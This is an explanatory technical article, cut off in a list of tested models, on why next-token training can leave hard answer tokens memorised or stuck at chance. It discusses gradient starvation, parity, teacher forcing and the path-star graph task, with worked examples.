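# Why next-token training leaves some positions in a sequence memorised instead of learned by a general rule

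## What next-token training optimises, and what it means for a position to be memorised

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers start nearly every large language model with next-token training. They feed a neural network a very large number of texts and, after each batch, adjust its parameters (internal numbers) so that the pieces that really came next receive a slightly higher probability.

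Next-token training gives uneven results, even within a single sequence. A network may predict some tokens by a rule that carries over to new texts. For others, it may have only stored the answers from its training examples, or learned only to narrow the options to a handful. Researchers disagree about whether the training method itself causes this. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that it does on at least one simple task.

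### Tokens, positions and the summed loss

The pieces are tokens, which are mostly fragments of words, along with punctuation and a few special markers. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of them for "echidna". A model has a fixed, finite vocabulary of tokens. The network, usually a transformer, takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over that vocabulary for each position in the sequence.

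Most controlled experiments split each sequence into a prompt that states a problem and an answer made up of tokens r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. An answer token's position is its place in that list. The answer prefix at position i consists of the correct answer tokens before that position, r₁ to rᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the prompt is a short detective puzzle that lists the surnames and addresses of five suspects. The answer has ten tokens, one for the culprit's surname and then nine for the address. The address tokens are easy tokens because a short rule predicts them: find the surname in the prompt and copy what follows it. The surname is a hard token because producing it on a new puzzle requires a computation of several steps.

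For one example, the next-token loss is

L = − Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to L, one at 0.99 adds 0.01, and one at 1/5 adds 1.61. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, set the procedure out as pseudocode. The program adds up the terms for the whole sequence, computes the gradient of the total (the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest), and takes a small step the other way.

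That step changes parameters that every position shares, so a change that improves the prediction of the street name may help, harm or not affect the prediction of the surname. The loss terms also shrink at different speeds, which makes gradient starvation possible, where one feature reduces the loss and so slows the learning of another.

Despite its name, next-token training optimises the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so L is exactly minus the log of that probability. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) makes this point for sequences in general, noting that one can cut a sequence anywhere and describe the same loss as training the model to predict everything after the cut from everything before it. A model that reaches the minimum has the best possible distribution over complete answers, so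 if next-token training goes wrong, it does so before the model reaches the minimum.

Williamson explains that the lowest possible expected loss equals the entropy of the data, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor that knows the true distribution. In a puzzle with a single right answer, the entropy is zero, so any remaining loss is due to the model.

### Correct prefixes in training, the model's own in generation

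During training, the network receives the prompt and the full correct answer together instead of generating the answer itself, a method called teacher forcing. A mask inside the network keeps the prediction at each position from using that token or any later one, so the network can make all its predictions in parallel, each based on the prompt and the correct answer tokens before it. In the detective puzzle, the network predicts the street given the correct surname, even if it gave that surname almost no probability one position earlier.

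When the trained model generates text, the program has no correct answer to give it. The program runs the model on the prompt, draws a token from the resulting distribution, appends it to the input, and runs the model again for each further token. From the second generated token onwards, the input includes the model's own earlier output and any mistakes in it.

The first answer token is a special case because no other answer tokens precede it. The network therefore predicts it from the same input in training and in generation, and an error there cannot result from an earlier error.

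### What the chain rule guarantees

The standard defence of next-token prediction rests on the chain rule of probability:

P(r₁, …, rₙ | prompt) = P(r₁ | prompt) × P(r₂ | prompt, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | prompt, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

This identity holds for every distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if a model's predictions equal the factors on the right, sampling from it one token at a time reproduces the original distribution exactly. A perfect next-token predictor therefore exists for any distribution, including one whose answers require planning. For the detective puzzle, this predictor puts all its probability on the culprit at position 1, so it completes the deduction before it outputs the first token, which is compatible with left-to-right output.

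The chain rule still holds when the most probable next token does not begin the most probable sequence. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while token B has probability 0.4 and only one. The chain rule correctly gives each sequence through A a probability of 0.06 and the sequence through B a probability of 0.4, but always taking the most probable token leads to A. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, write that the rule "can break down" in such cases, but the problem they describe comes from how tokens are chosen.

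The argument guarantees that a predictor exists, but it doesn't bound the predictor's size or running time. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a proof by Lin and colleagues (2021) that predicting certain next tokens in some formal languages may need more than polynomial time or more than polynomially many parameters. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a finite training set is enough to identify the right predictor. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem by Foster and colleagues on this problem. Suppose the true distribution is one of N candidate models, and we choose the candidate with the lowest summed loss on n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 2) between the chosen model and the true distribution is at most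 2 log(N/δ)/n. The length of the sequences does not appear in the bound.

The bound is encouraging for very large n but barely constrains the results of the experiments in question. By a rough count, a small transformer with 20 million 16-bit parameters has log N above 200 million. With 200,000 training examples, the bound is above 2,000, but the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 2. A network can therefore fit every training answer and fail on every new one without contradicting the theorem.

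The theorem also assumes that we have found the candidate with the lowest loss. Gradient descent only takes small downhill steps from a random start, and the chain rule of probability can't be used to predict where those steps lead.

### Errors that accumulate during generation

The best-known criticism of next-token predictors is that errors accumulate during generation, which is a separate problem from memorisation. If a model errs with probability ε at each token even when its prefix is correct, the probability that it generates all L tokens of an answer correctly is about (1 − ε)ᴸ. With ε = 0.01 and L = 200, the probability of at least one error is about 0.866.

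The same arithmetic has a more optimistic implication, which is that a small gain in per-step accuracy makes much longer tasks possible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that the probability of success falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the per-step accuracy. This gives about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent.

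Real models depart from the formula. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum, one word per turn. The open model Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but kept fewer than half of the sums correct through 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 dropped as the share of errors rose. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not show this effect.

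Rohatgi and colleagues give a theoretical reason why sequence length might matter. They show that when no candidate model matches the true distribution exactly, next-token training can select one whose squared distance from that distribution grows in proportion to sequence length, even when another candidate is at a small, fixed distance.

All of this assumes a model that predicts well from a correct prefix. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this from the case where training never produced such a model. If a network puts probability 1/5 on each suspect, it fails at the first token, however long the address is. They add that a program which checks the output and backtracks can correct a model whose errors accumulate, but not one that failed in training. This seems too strong when there are few candidates, because trying the five suspects in turn with a reliable checker will find the culprit,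 although the checker rather than the model then identifies the culprit.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measures the two problems separately for a model that learns to imitate another model. On 1,000 held-out responses of more than 100 tokens, it adds up the divergence between the two models' predictions, once with correct prefixes and once with prefixes that the imitating model generated itself. The difference between the totals is due to propagated errors, and it grows with length. The divergence that remains under correct prefixes is due to the training problem.

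### Three outcomes for one position

Consider one position, always with the correct answer prefix. Training can leave it in one of three states.

The network may have a general mechanism for predicting the token at a position, a computation that gives the right token on new examples from the same distribution. It may instead have memorised the position, which means it predicts the token well on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Or the position may be at a chance plateau, where the network spreads its probability over the plausible options and the loss stops falling, even on the training data.

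We can tell them apart by measuring accuracy at that position on both the training examples and examples held out of training. Accuracy is the share of examples in which the model gives the correct token the highest probability. The numbers below are invented and describe three models at position 1 of the detective puzzle, where chance accuracy is 20 per cent.

| Invented model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Training loss | Held-out loss | State of position 1 |
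|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 0.03 | general mechanism |
| B | 100% | 20% | 0.02 | 4.2 | memorised |
| C | 20% | 20% | 1.61 | 1.61 | chance plateau |

Chance accuracy is one in five, rather than one in the vocabulary size, because even model C has learned that a suspect's surname comes first. Telling the three models apart takes both training and held-out accuracy, since held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish B from C and training accuracy doesn't distinguish A from B. B and C are right equally often on held-out data, but their losses differ because B puts nearly all its probability on one suspect, usually the wrong one, while C spreads its probability across the suspects. Bachmann and Nagarajan found B's pattern on the path-star graph, a puzzle in which the model must choose one of several equal-length paths out of a centre. Their models fitted the training answers completely,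 but on most of the graphs their accuracy on the first step of a new path was about the same as random guessing.

The held-out examples must come from the same distribution as the training set, or a model with a sound rule for ten-line puzzles may fail on twenty-line puzzles and look as if it had memorised. They must also differ in substance from the training examples. If the space of possible prompts is small, the training set may contain nearly all of them, and a model that has stored the answers will look as if it had learned a rule. Changing the names in a prompt does not always prevent this, as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out for graphs given as a shuffled list of edges. A list of three edges has only six orders, so a network could store the answer's position in the list for each order and copy whatever name it finds there.

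With online data, which a program generates afresh at every step, almost every training example is new. The two accuracies therefore coincide, and a position can show a general mechanism or a plateau but almost never memorisation. The test also describes a network only at the moment it is run. Some networks begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, which is known as grokking. To avoid missing such late generalisation, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data.

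### How an average hides a failed position

Researchers commonly report the loss as an average over tokens, which can hide a failure on a single token. Model C names the wrong culprit in four puzzles out of five and then gives that suspect's address, so the whole answer is wrong. But if each of the nine address tokens has a loss of 0.001, the average loss is only 0.16. A network that began by spreading its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have started at 10.8, so the training curve would suggest success, as would the per-token accuracy of 92 per cent.

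Longer answers make the failure harder to spot. If the address took 99 tokens, the average loss would be 0.017 and the accuracy per token 99.2 per cent, but four in five answers would still be wrong. Model B's training loss is close to zero even at position 1, so only held-out examples show the failure.

A further obstacle in ordinary text is that nobody knows the entropy of each token. Williamson gives the example of a missing symbol in a geometry proof. A mathematician who reads only the surrounding paragraph can tell that the symbol stands for a point, but not which point. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. If a model spreads its probability over the plausible points, its loss there looks just like the loss caused by real ambiguity in the text.

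## How a summed loss shares its gradient among positions

All positions share each parameter update, so whether an easy token can interfere with learning a hard one depends on what each position contributes to that update.

### The gradient at one position

At each position, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token v in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵥ = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ). If c is the correct token, the loss at that position is

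ℓ = −log p꜀ = −z꜀ + log Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to zᵥ is −1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The derivative of the second term is exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ), which is pᵥ again. Therefore

∂ℓ/∂zᵥ = pᵥ − yᵥ

where yᵥ is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise. This list of differences is the residual. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, use the two-option version of the same formula.

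In the detective puzzle, a network that gives each of the five suspects a probability of 0.2 has a residual of −0.8 for the culprit and +0.2 for each of the other four, which makes a vector of length 0.89. When the network predicts a street name with probability 0.99, the residual is −0.01 for the correct token and +0.01 shared among all the rest, so its length is at most 0.014. The residual at the culprit's surname is more than 60 times as long.

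Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, multiplies each residual by Jᵢ, the matrix of derivatives of the logits at position i with respect to the parameters:

∇L = Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

A fitted token therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, unless its logits are extremely sensitive to the parameters. Because the gradient is a sum over positions, large terms from other positions do not shrink the surname's term.

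### Drowning out and lost help

There are two explanations of how easy tokens might harm hard ones, and people often confuse them because "gradient starvation" can refer to either.

One is drowning out, where the easy tokens' gradients are so large that the hard token barely influences the update. This can happen before the network has learned anything, because every residual has a length of about 1 and there are nine address tokens to one surname token. But the imbalance ends once the network has fitted the addresses, and until then the sum still includes the surname's term at full size.

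Some common additions to gradient descent do create competition between tokens. Many developers clip the gradient, scaling the whole sum down when its size exceeds a limit. The optimiser Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. Both reduce the hard token's effect while the easy tokens' gradients are large, and stop soon after those gradients fall.

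The other explanation, lost help, is that the hard token keeps its own gradient but other tokens stop training a feature needed to predict it. A network could predict the street by working out the culprit from the clues and then copying the address. If it had to do this, all ten answer tokens would train the deduction. Under teacher forcing, however, the network receives the correct surname as input and can copy what follows it in the prompt, a shortcut of the kind that Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat. Once copying works, the nine address residuals are close to zero and no longer train the deduction. The surname's residual is still 0.89, but it is now the only one training the deduction.

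The two explanations predict different results if we remove the easy tokens from the loss. If their gradient was outweighing the surname's, the model should now learn the surname faster. If the problem is instead that the other tokens no longer require the deduction and so no longer help the model learn it, removing the easy tokens won't help. We would need to change the task so that the other tokens require the deduction again.

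### Two features competing for one residual

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" for competition between features of the same example. They analysed a one-hidden-layer network that sorts inputs into two classes. Every example of the first class contains feature A, and a fraction λ of them also contain feature B. Neither feature occurs in the second class, so any example containing B must belong to the first. But the gradient for B is proportional to the residual on the examples that contain it, and learning A shrinks that residual.

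Suppose training stops when the network gives every example of the first class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that its probability for an input with only B is then at most

1 / (1 + exp(−λ log((1 − δ)/δ)))

B's logit is at most λ times A's, where λ is the fraction of examples in which B occurs. If B occurs in a tenth of the examples and training continues until the model is 99.99 per cent confident on A, its confidence on B is at most 72 per cent.

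They also brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a network to tell the two animals apart. It classified every altered test image correctly but only 43.2 per cent of the unaltered ones. The network clearly relied on brightness, but accuracy alone can't show that a shrinking residual was the reason.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a more general definition. They consider a very wide network, which they approximate as a linear function of its parameters, so that its features stay fixed during training. The network chooses between two classes, and the loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on large parameters. Each feature j has a strength sⱼ, and zⱼ* is the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

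dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

so that making i stronger reduces what the network learns about j. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength that are weakly coupled, meaning that both contribute to the outputs on the same examples. If each feature belongs to a single example of its own, the equations separate and there is no starvation.

The uncoupled case matters for sequences because a street token and a surname token have separate residuals, so fitting the street doesn't use up the residual at the surname. Starvation in the original sense happens at the street's own position, where copying and deduction both predict the same token and the network learns copying first. The network learns to predict the surname less well only because the deduction gets less training.

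Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting when the dominant feature also works on new data. Copying also gives the correct street on new puzzles, so ignoring the deduction does no harm at that position.

### A worked example of lost help

The following toy model is an invented illustration. There are m training puzzles, and each has K tokens that can use the same general feature. For token k of puzzle a, the logit of the correct answer leads the alternatives by

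fₐₖ = e·g + wₐₖ

Here g is a weight that all tokens share, and e is the strength of the general feature. Each private weight wₐₖ affects only one token of one puzzle, so it represents memorisation and contributes nothing on a new puzzle.

The loss is the sum over the K tokens, averaged over the m puzzles. Let rₐₖ = −∂ℓ/∂fₐₖ, which is one minus the probability of the correct token. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

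dg/dt = (e/m) Σₐ Σₖ rₐₖ and dwₐₖ/dt = rₐₖ/m

If all residuals equal r, the double sum has mK identical terms, so dg/dt = K e r. Let R be the total of r over training time. Starting from zero, g reaches K e R and each private weight reaches R/m. The general feature then contributes e·g = K e² R to the lead, the private weight contributes R/m, and the general feature's share of the fit is

K e² / (K e² + 1/m)

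R cancels, so the share is the same throughout training. The table uses e = 0.1. Its last column assumes five suspects and training until the correct name has a 99 per cent probability on the training puzzles.

| Tokens using the feature, K | Training puzzles, m | General feature's share | Probability of the correct name on a new puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 83% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 30% |
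| 1 | 1,000 | 91% | 98% |

The share depends on K and m only through their product. If nine out of ten tokens stop helping, the effect on the share is therefore the same as losing nine tenths of the training puzzles, and ten times as many puzzles would make up for it.

The assumption of equal residuals fails when the model can copy some tokens. Let Rₖ be the total residual that token k accumulates, the same in every puzzle. The share at the hard token j is then e² Σₖ Rₖ / (e² Σₖ Rₖ + Rⱼ/m). If copying fits the nine address tokens so quickly that each accumulates a tenth of the surname's residual Rⱼ, then Σₖ Rₖ is 1.9 Rⱼ. With ten puzzles, the share falls from 50 to 16 per cent.

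In this formula, easy tokens take nothing away from the surname. Adding a hundred tokens that never use the general feature would leave the share unchanged. The surname therefore loses help in this model without being drowned out.

### What real networks add

The toy model overstates how well positions generalise. Any positive share puts the correct name ahead on a new puzzle, so no position would count as memorised by the accuracy test. A real network has no strictly private weights, so the weights that store the training answers also shift its predictions on new puzzles. This noise can outweigh a small contribution from the general rule.

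A bigger difference is that e stays fixed in the toy model. A randomly initialised network has no feature for "the suspect who fits all the clues", so training has to build one. If e is trainable too, e and g each grow at a rate proportional to the other, and K multiplies both rates. Their product grows slowly at first and then quickly, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues derive for their two-layer network. With ten tokens instead of one, the early growth rate is ten times as high, so help from other tokens matters even more than the table suggests. Without that help, the feature may develop only after memorisation has removed most of the residual. But compounding growth can also let a feature that starts near zero overtake the stored answers, so the share in the toy model is a poor forecast for any particular network.

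Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, gives direct evidence that fixed features are a bad approximation. Honarvar recorded small networks as they learned a sine curve and split their parameter changes into a few collective directions. When the effect of each direction was recomputed during training, ten directions reproduced the accumulated change in the outputs almost perfectly after 20,000 epochs (R² of 0.998 over 15 runs). The reconstruction got steadily worse when the effects were frozen at their initial values.

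Honarvar also trained small transformers on three next-token tasks, in 675 runs that all reached perfect training accuracy. The effective number of directions behind the change in the outputs was 3.8 for copying a visible token, 11.0 for finding the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol, and 13.0 for memorising random labels. The networks' parameters moved differently for copying and memorising, even though training accuracy was the same.

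### Large gradients that cancel

A large residual on every example doesn't guarantee progress, because the update averages over examples and their contributions can cancel.

Parity is the standard case. The input is a string of d random bits, and the answer is whether a secret subset of them contains an odd or even number of ones. If the subset has three bits, exactly half of the inputs in which the first of those bits is one have an odd count. Half of these examples push the weight on that bit up and the other half push it down, so the total is zero. The same is true for any two of the three bits. Only a feature that combines all three correlates with the answer.

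Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measure how much the gradient depends on which subset is the secret one. They fix the parameters, draw the subset at random, and calculate the variance of the expected gradient. For the 2ᵈ possible parities, this variance is at most

G² / 2ᵈ

where G² bounds the average squared size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its parameters.

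With squared loss, the target h affects the gradient only through the average of h(x) times the derivative of the output. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so we can treat them as perpendicular axes. The squared projections of the derivative onto these axes add up to at most its squared length, which is at most G². There are 2ᵈ axes, so the average squared projection is at most G²/2ᵈ, or about a billionth of G² when d = 30.

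The bound holds for every architecture and also covers a family of classification losses that includes binary cross-entropy. In an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a network with one hidden layer did no better than guessing once d reached about 30.

The training data do contain enough information to identify the subset. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, can recover it from a number of examples proportional to d. The bound also does not rule out every form of gradient training. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) show that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the initial network is carefully constructed.

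*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) proves a more general bound that also depends on the inputs, becoming looser when two randomly drawn inputs are more likely to be the same. The bound therefore allows the gradient to be informative when the inputs are chosen less uniformly, but doesn't guarantee it.

With a finite training set, the cancellation is incomplete. The average of n random pushes of size 1 is typically about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. For d = 30, the bound limits the typical signal about the secret subset to about 0.00003 on the same scale. Nearly all of the remaining gradient therefore comes from random patterns in the particular examples, and a network that follows it will memorise the hard token in each one. With online data, the examples don't repeat, so these patterns change at every step and average out, and the network is likely to stay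 at a chance plateau on the same token.

Real ambiguity in text produces the same pattern. If two names are equally likely whatever the context, the best prediction gives each a probability of one half. The residual then has a length of 0.71 on every example, however long training continues, but averages to zero across examples. We therefore can't use large gradients on individual examples to identify which tokens the network can still learn.

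Another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows how extra loss terms can prevent the cancellation. Each input consisted of k small images of a line sloping up or down, and the answer was the parity of the slopes. Networks trained only on the final answer succeeded with one or two images but failed with three, even after 20,000 steps. When the researchers added a loss for the slope of each image, the networks learned within 2,500 steps. Without the extra loss, the ratio of the average gradient to its variation across examples was close to zero with three or more images.

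This is the opposite of lost help, because the additional terms train an intermediate step that the final answer needs. They also help more than one answer token usually helps another, because the slope labels specify the intermediate result directly.

### Syntax and variable tokens in synthetic code

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, apply the idea of gradient starvation to different kinds of tokens. They trained a four-layer transformer on generated programs that assign a value to a variable, as in "LET v1 = 5;", and later return it with "RETURN v1". Syntax tokens such as "LET" and ";" follow a fixed pattern, but to give the right value, the network has to find where the program assigned it.

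Their first argument is about curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes along a direction. Near a minimum, the gradient along a direction is roughly the curvature times the remaining distance to the minimum. If syntax directions have much higher curvature than variable directions and the distances are similar, syntax dominates the gradient.

In the same approximation, this is true only at the start. Under gradient flow, the distance left along a direction with curvature λ shrinks as exp(−λt). If syntax has ten times the curvature of the variables, its gradient falls below theirs while they still have 77 per cent of their distance to go. The syntax curvature doesn't affect the variables' progress under gradient flow, but it does in practice, because gradient descent becomes unstable when its step size exceeds 2/λ for the steepest direction. Steep syntax directions therefore force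 a small step size everywhere, which slows the learning of variables but does not stop it.

Zhao and Du also prove a theorem about attention, the operation by which a transformer gathers information from earlier tokens. Attention gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a syntax token with score s₁ has nearly all the weight, while the useful token has a lower score s₂. The gradient with respect to s₂ contains the useful token's weight as a factor, and this weight is approximately exp(−(s₁ − s₂)). If the loss has bounded sensitivity to the attention weights, the gradient therefore shrinks exponentially as the gap s₁ − s₂ grows. The factor is about 0.007 for a gap of 5 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10.

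In this mechanism, the residual at the hard token stays large, but the signal shrinks on its way back to the attention score because part of Jᵢ in the gradient formula has become tiny. This differs from both drowning out and lost help. The theorem describes an attention head where this has already happened. It does not show that training leads to this state, or that the model cannot escape this state through another head.

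Zhao and Du recorded the average gradient norm for the embeddings of variable tokens and syntax tokens, where an embedding is the vector that represents a token at the network's input. Early in training, the loss was high, but the gradients for variable tokens were small, about the same size as those for syntax tokens. Then the variable gradients surged. Zhao and Du interpret this delayed surge as evidence that something had been actively inhibiting the variable circuit.

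The measurements don't establish this. If syntax were keeping the network from learning the variables by dominating the gradient, its gradients should have been much larger than theirs, and they weren't. The gradient norms also don't correspond to individual positions in the loss. The embedding of v1 receives gradient from every later prediction that depends on v1, so its gradient is small whenever the network isn't yet using v1, whatever the reason. A feature that grows slowly at first and then quickly would produce a similar burst without any inhibition.

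Zhao and Du's interventions are better evidence. The network learned the variable task sooner when they set the syntax tokens' embedding gradients to zero, and it learned the task later when they added noise to the variable tokens' gradients. Removing the syntax markers from the programs also shortened the plateau. Syntax tokens do seem to have slowed learning, but all these runs used the same random seed, so some of the difference in timing may be due to chance. Zeroing the embedding gradients also didn't remove the losses at syntax positions, which still trained every other weight, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the summed loss excludes easy tokens.

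### Whether easy tokens have larger gradients

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, make the strongest claim for drowning out. Their position paper is about fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on example answers. They write that the expected gradient norm is much larger for easy tokens than for hard ones. They argue that driving the loss on easy tokens to near zero uses up the optimisation budget before the model can learn rarer features. To support the claim about gradient norms, they cite earlier work, including *Gradient Starvation*, whose theorem is about features that share an example.

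The inequality is hard to reconcile with the gradient formula once the model has fitted the easy tokens. The length of a residual is at most √2 (1 − p꜀). For a token with probability 0.99 to have a larger gradient than a surname with probability 1/5, its logits would have to be over 60 times as sensitive to the parameters, or over 600 times for a token with probability 0.999. Shen and colleagues point out that easy tokens are far more common, but this doesn't explain the inequality, which compares averages per token.

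Many easy tokens together could still outweigh one hard token. If a hundred tokens predicted with probability 0.99 all pushed in the same direction, their combined residual could reach 1.4, compared with 0.89 for the surname. At 0.999, it would be at most 0.14. Even when the easy total is larger, it does not reduce the surname's contribution, except to the extent that clipping or an optimiser such as Adam limits the size of the total update.

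Shen and colleagues recommend giving trivial tokens less weight in the loss, and they cite several methods that do this. Whichever tokens have the larger gradients, this could help by reducing noise or allowing larger steps. But it wouldn't restore the contribution that trivial tokens once made to learning the general feature. In the worked example, giving the surname ten times the weight speeds up learning of the general feature and the private weights alike, so the general feature's share doesn't rise. Setting the weight of the address tokens to zero removes the little they still contributed to the general feature, and its share falls from 16 to 9 per cent.

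## Finding a path in a graph given in the prompt

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle in which one token of the answer is hard to predict and a short rule predicts every other token. The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which d paths of equal length run outwards from a central node and never meet. The prompt lists the graph's edges (pairs of connected nodes) in random order, then names the centre and a goal, which is the last node of one path. The model must write out the path from the centre to the goal.

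Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths:

```
          ┌→ 8 → 2  → 7
centre 4 ─┼→ 5 → 10 → 6
          └→ 9 → 1  → 3

Edge list:  4 5,  2 7,  9 1,  5 10,  4 8,  1 3,  10 6,  4 9,  8 2
Query:      from 4 to 7
Answer:     4 8 2 7
```

In each pair, the node nearer the centre comes first. The labels are random, so node 7 in one graph is unrelated to node 7 in the next. The answer starts with the centre, which the model can copy from the query. The token that is hard to predict is the node after the centre, called the "first node" below. In this example it is 8.

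It's easier to find the 8 by working backwards from 7 than by tracing each path outwards until one reaches 7. The only pair that ends in 7 is "2 7", the only pair that ends in 2 is "8 2", and the pair that ends in 8 starts at the centre. Working backwards never involves a choice, because only the centre has more than one edge leading away from it.

### The Clever Hans cheat

Under teacher forcing, a network that predicts the token after 8 has the correct 8 in its input, so it can find the pair that begins with 8 and output the other half, 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but stopped tapping when it noticed involuntary cues from its trainer. Transformers learn this look-up easily because it only takes an induction head, a common attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and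 outputs what followed it.

The cheat is a correct rule that gives the right next node on every new graph, and a perfect next-token predictor could use it. It doesn't result from a shortage of data, since it would fit the later nodes of infinitely many training graphs. But the rule doesn't use the goal, so a network that learns it has learned nothing about how to find a path to a particular node.

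The cheat fails at the first node because three pairs begin with 4, so a one-step look-up can only narrow the options to 8, 5 and 9.

In most of the experiments, each path has four nodes after the centre, and the labels are numbers from 0 to 99. We can calculate roughly how the loss should develop with five paths, leaving out the centre token:

| State of the network | Loss at the first node | Loss at the three later nodes | Total |
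|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 labels equally likely | 4.61 | 13.82 | 18.42 |
| Later nodes fitted, five neighbours of the centre equally likely | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| First node memorised, on training graphs | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| First node memorised, on new graphs | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

The last two rows assume that the network gives one neighbour a probability of 0.99 and splits the remainder among the other four.

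Once the network has fitted the later nodes, more than nine tenths of the loss is gone. The remaining loss, ln 5 = 1.61, is all at the first node, where it has plateaued at chance level. With a finite training set, the network can leave this plateau by memorising which neighbour was correct in each training graph. If it does, its loss at the first node of a new graph will be slightly higher than before training.

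Frydenlund recorded the order in which a small transformer learned the positions in graphs with three paths of equal length. It reached full accuracy on the centre first, then the goal, then the two nodes in between. It learned the goal early because the paths were equally long, so it could copy the goal from the query into the last position without using the graph. At the first node after the centre, accuracy rose on training graphs but stayed at chance on validation graphs.

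### The search for a rule at the first node

Once the network has used the cheat to remove the loss at the later nodes, only the loss at the first node still trains it to find the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is too little to learn from, and they call the first node an indecipherable token.

Suppose the network has to build its procedure out of l steps, each chosen from a set C of candidate operations. One candidate might find a node in the edge list and output the token just before it, while another might output the token two places before it. The backward solution needs the right operation at every step. If even one is wrong, the procedure jumps to an unrelated part of the list and predicts the first node no better than if every step were wrong. The loss therefore doesn't fall until all l steps are right, so the learner has to search the |C|ˡ possible combinations blindly.

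Suppose a task requires composing l operations from a set C, and changing any one of them completely changes each of the first k answer tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan state as a proposition that learning the task from those k tokens alone then takes time of order at least |C|ˡ. If every node on the path supplied its own training signal, the learner could find the operations one at a time. With ten candidate operations at each of 18 steps, a blind search covers 10¹⁸ combinations, while a step-by-step search needs about 180 trials. Learning from the first k tokens alone resembles learning parity, where only the complete combination of secret bits correlates with the answer.

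The proposition depends on several assumptions, which Bachmann and Nagarajan list themselves:

- The model has no helpful experience. A model that has already practised path-finding with the intermediate steps written out could reuse what it learned.
- The learner doesn't favour repeating one operation. If it did, it would need only about |C| trials, because the backward solution performs the same look-up at every step.
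- The solution is a chain of steps. A network could instead join edges into two-step links, then join those into four-step links, so that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the path length.
- The path is long enough. If only one node lies between the centre and the goal, a single look-up finds it.

The path-star task seems to violate the second assumption, although a standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it has no built-in tendency to repeat an operation. Bachmann and Nagarajan respond that one could design variants whose steps differ. On the third assumption, Frydenlund wrote out a program of the joining kind and showed that a transformer without the left-to-right mask can implement it. This does not show whether gradient descent would find such a program.

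The exponential count also explains less about short paths than about long ones. With four nodes after the centre, three look-ups lead from the goal to the first node. Ten candidate operations for each would give only 1,000 combinations, which are easy to search. Much of the difficulty presumably comes from building the look-ups at all, since a network starts from random weights rather than a set of working operations. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe their arguments as empirical and conceptual, and they offer no formal proof.

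### What the trained models did on new graphs

For each combination of path number and path length, Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 examples and drew the test graphs from the same distribution as the training graphs. Unfamiliar graph sizes therefore can't explain a failure. They tested three models:

- GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer that they trained from scratch.
- GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer already trained on ordinary text.
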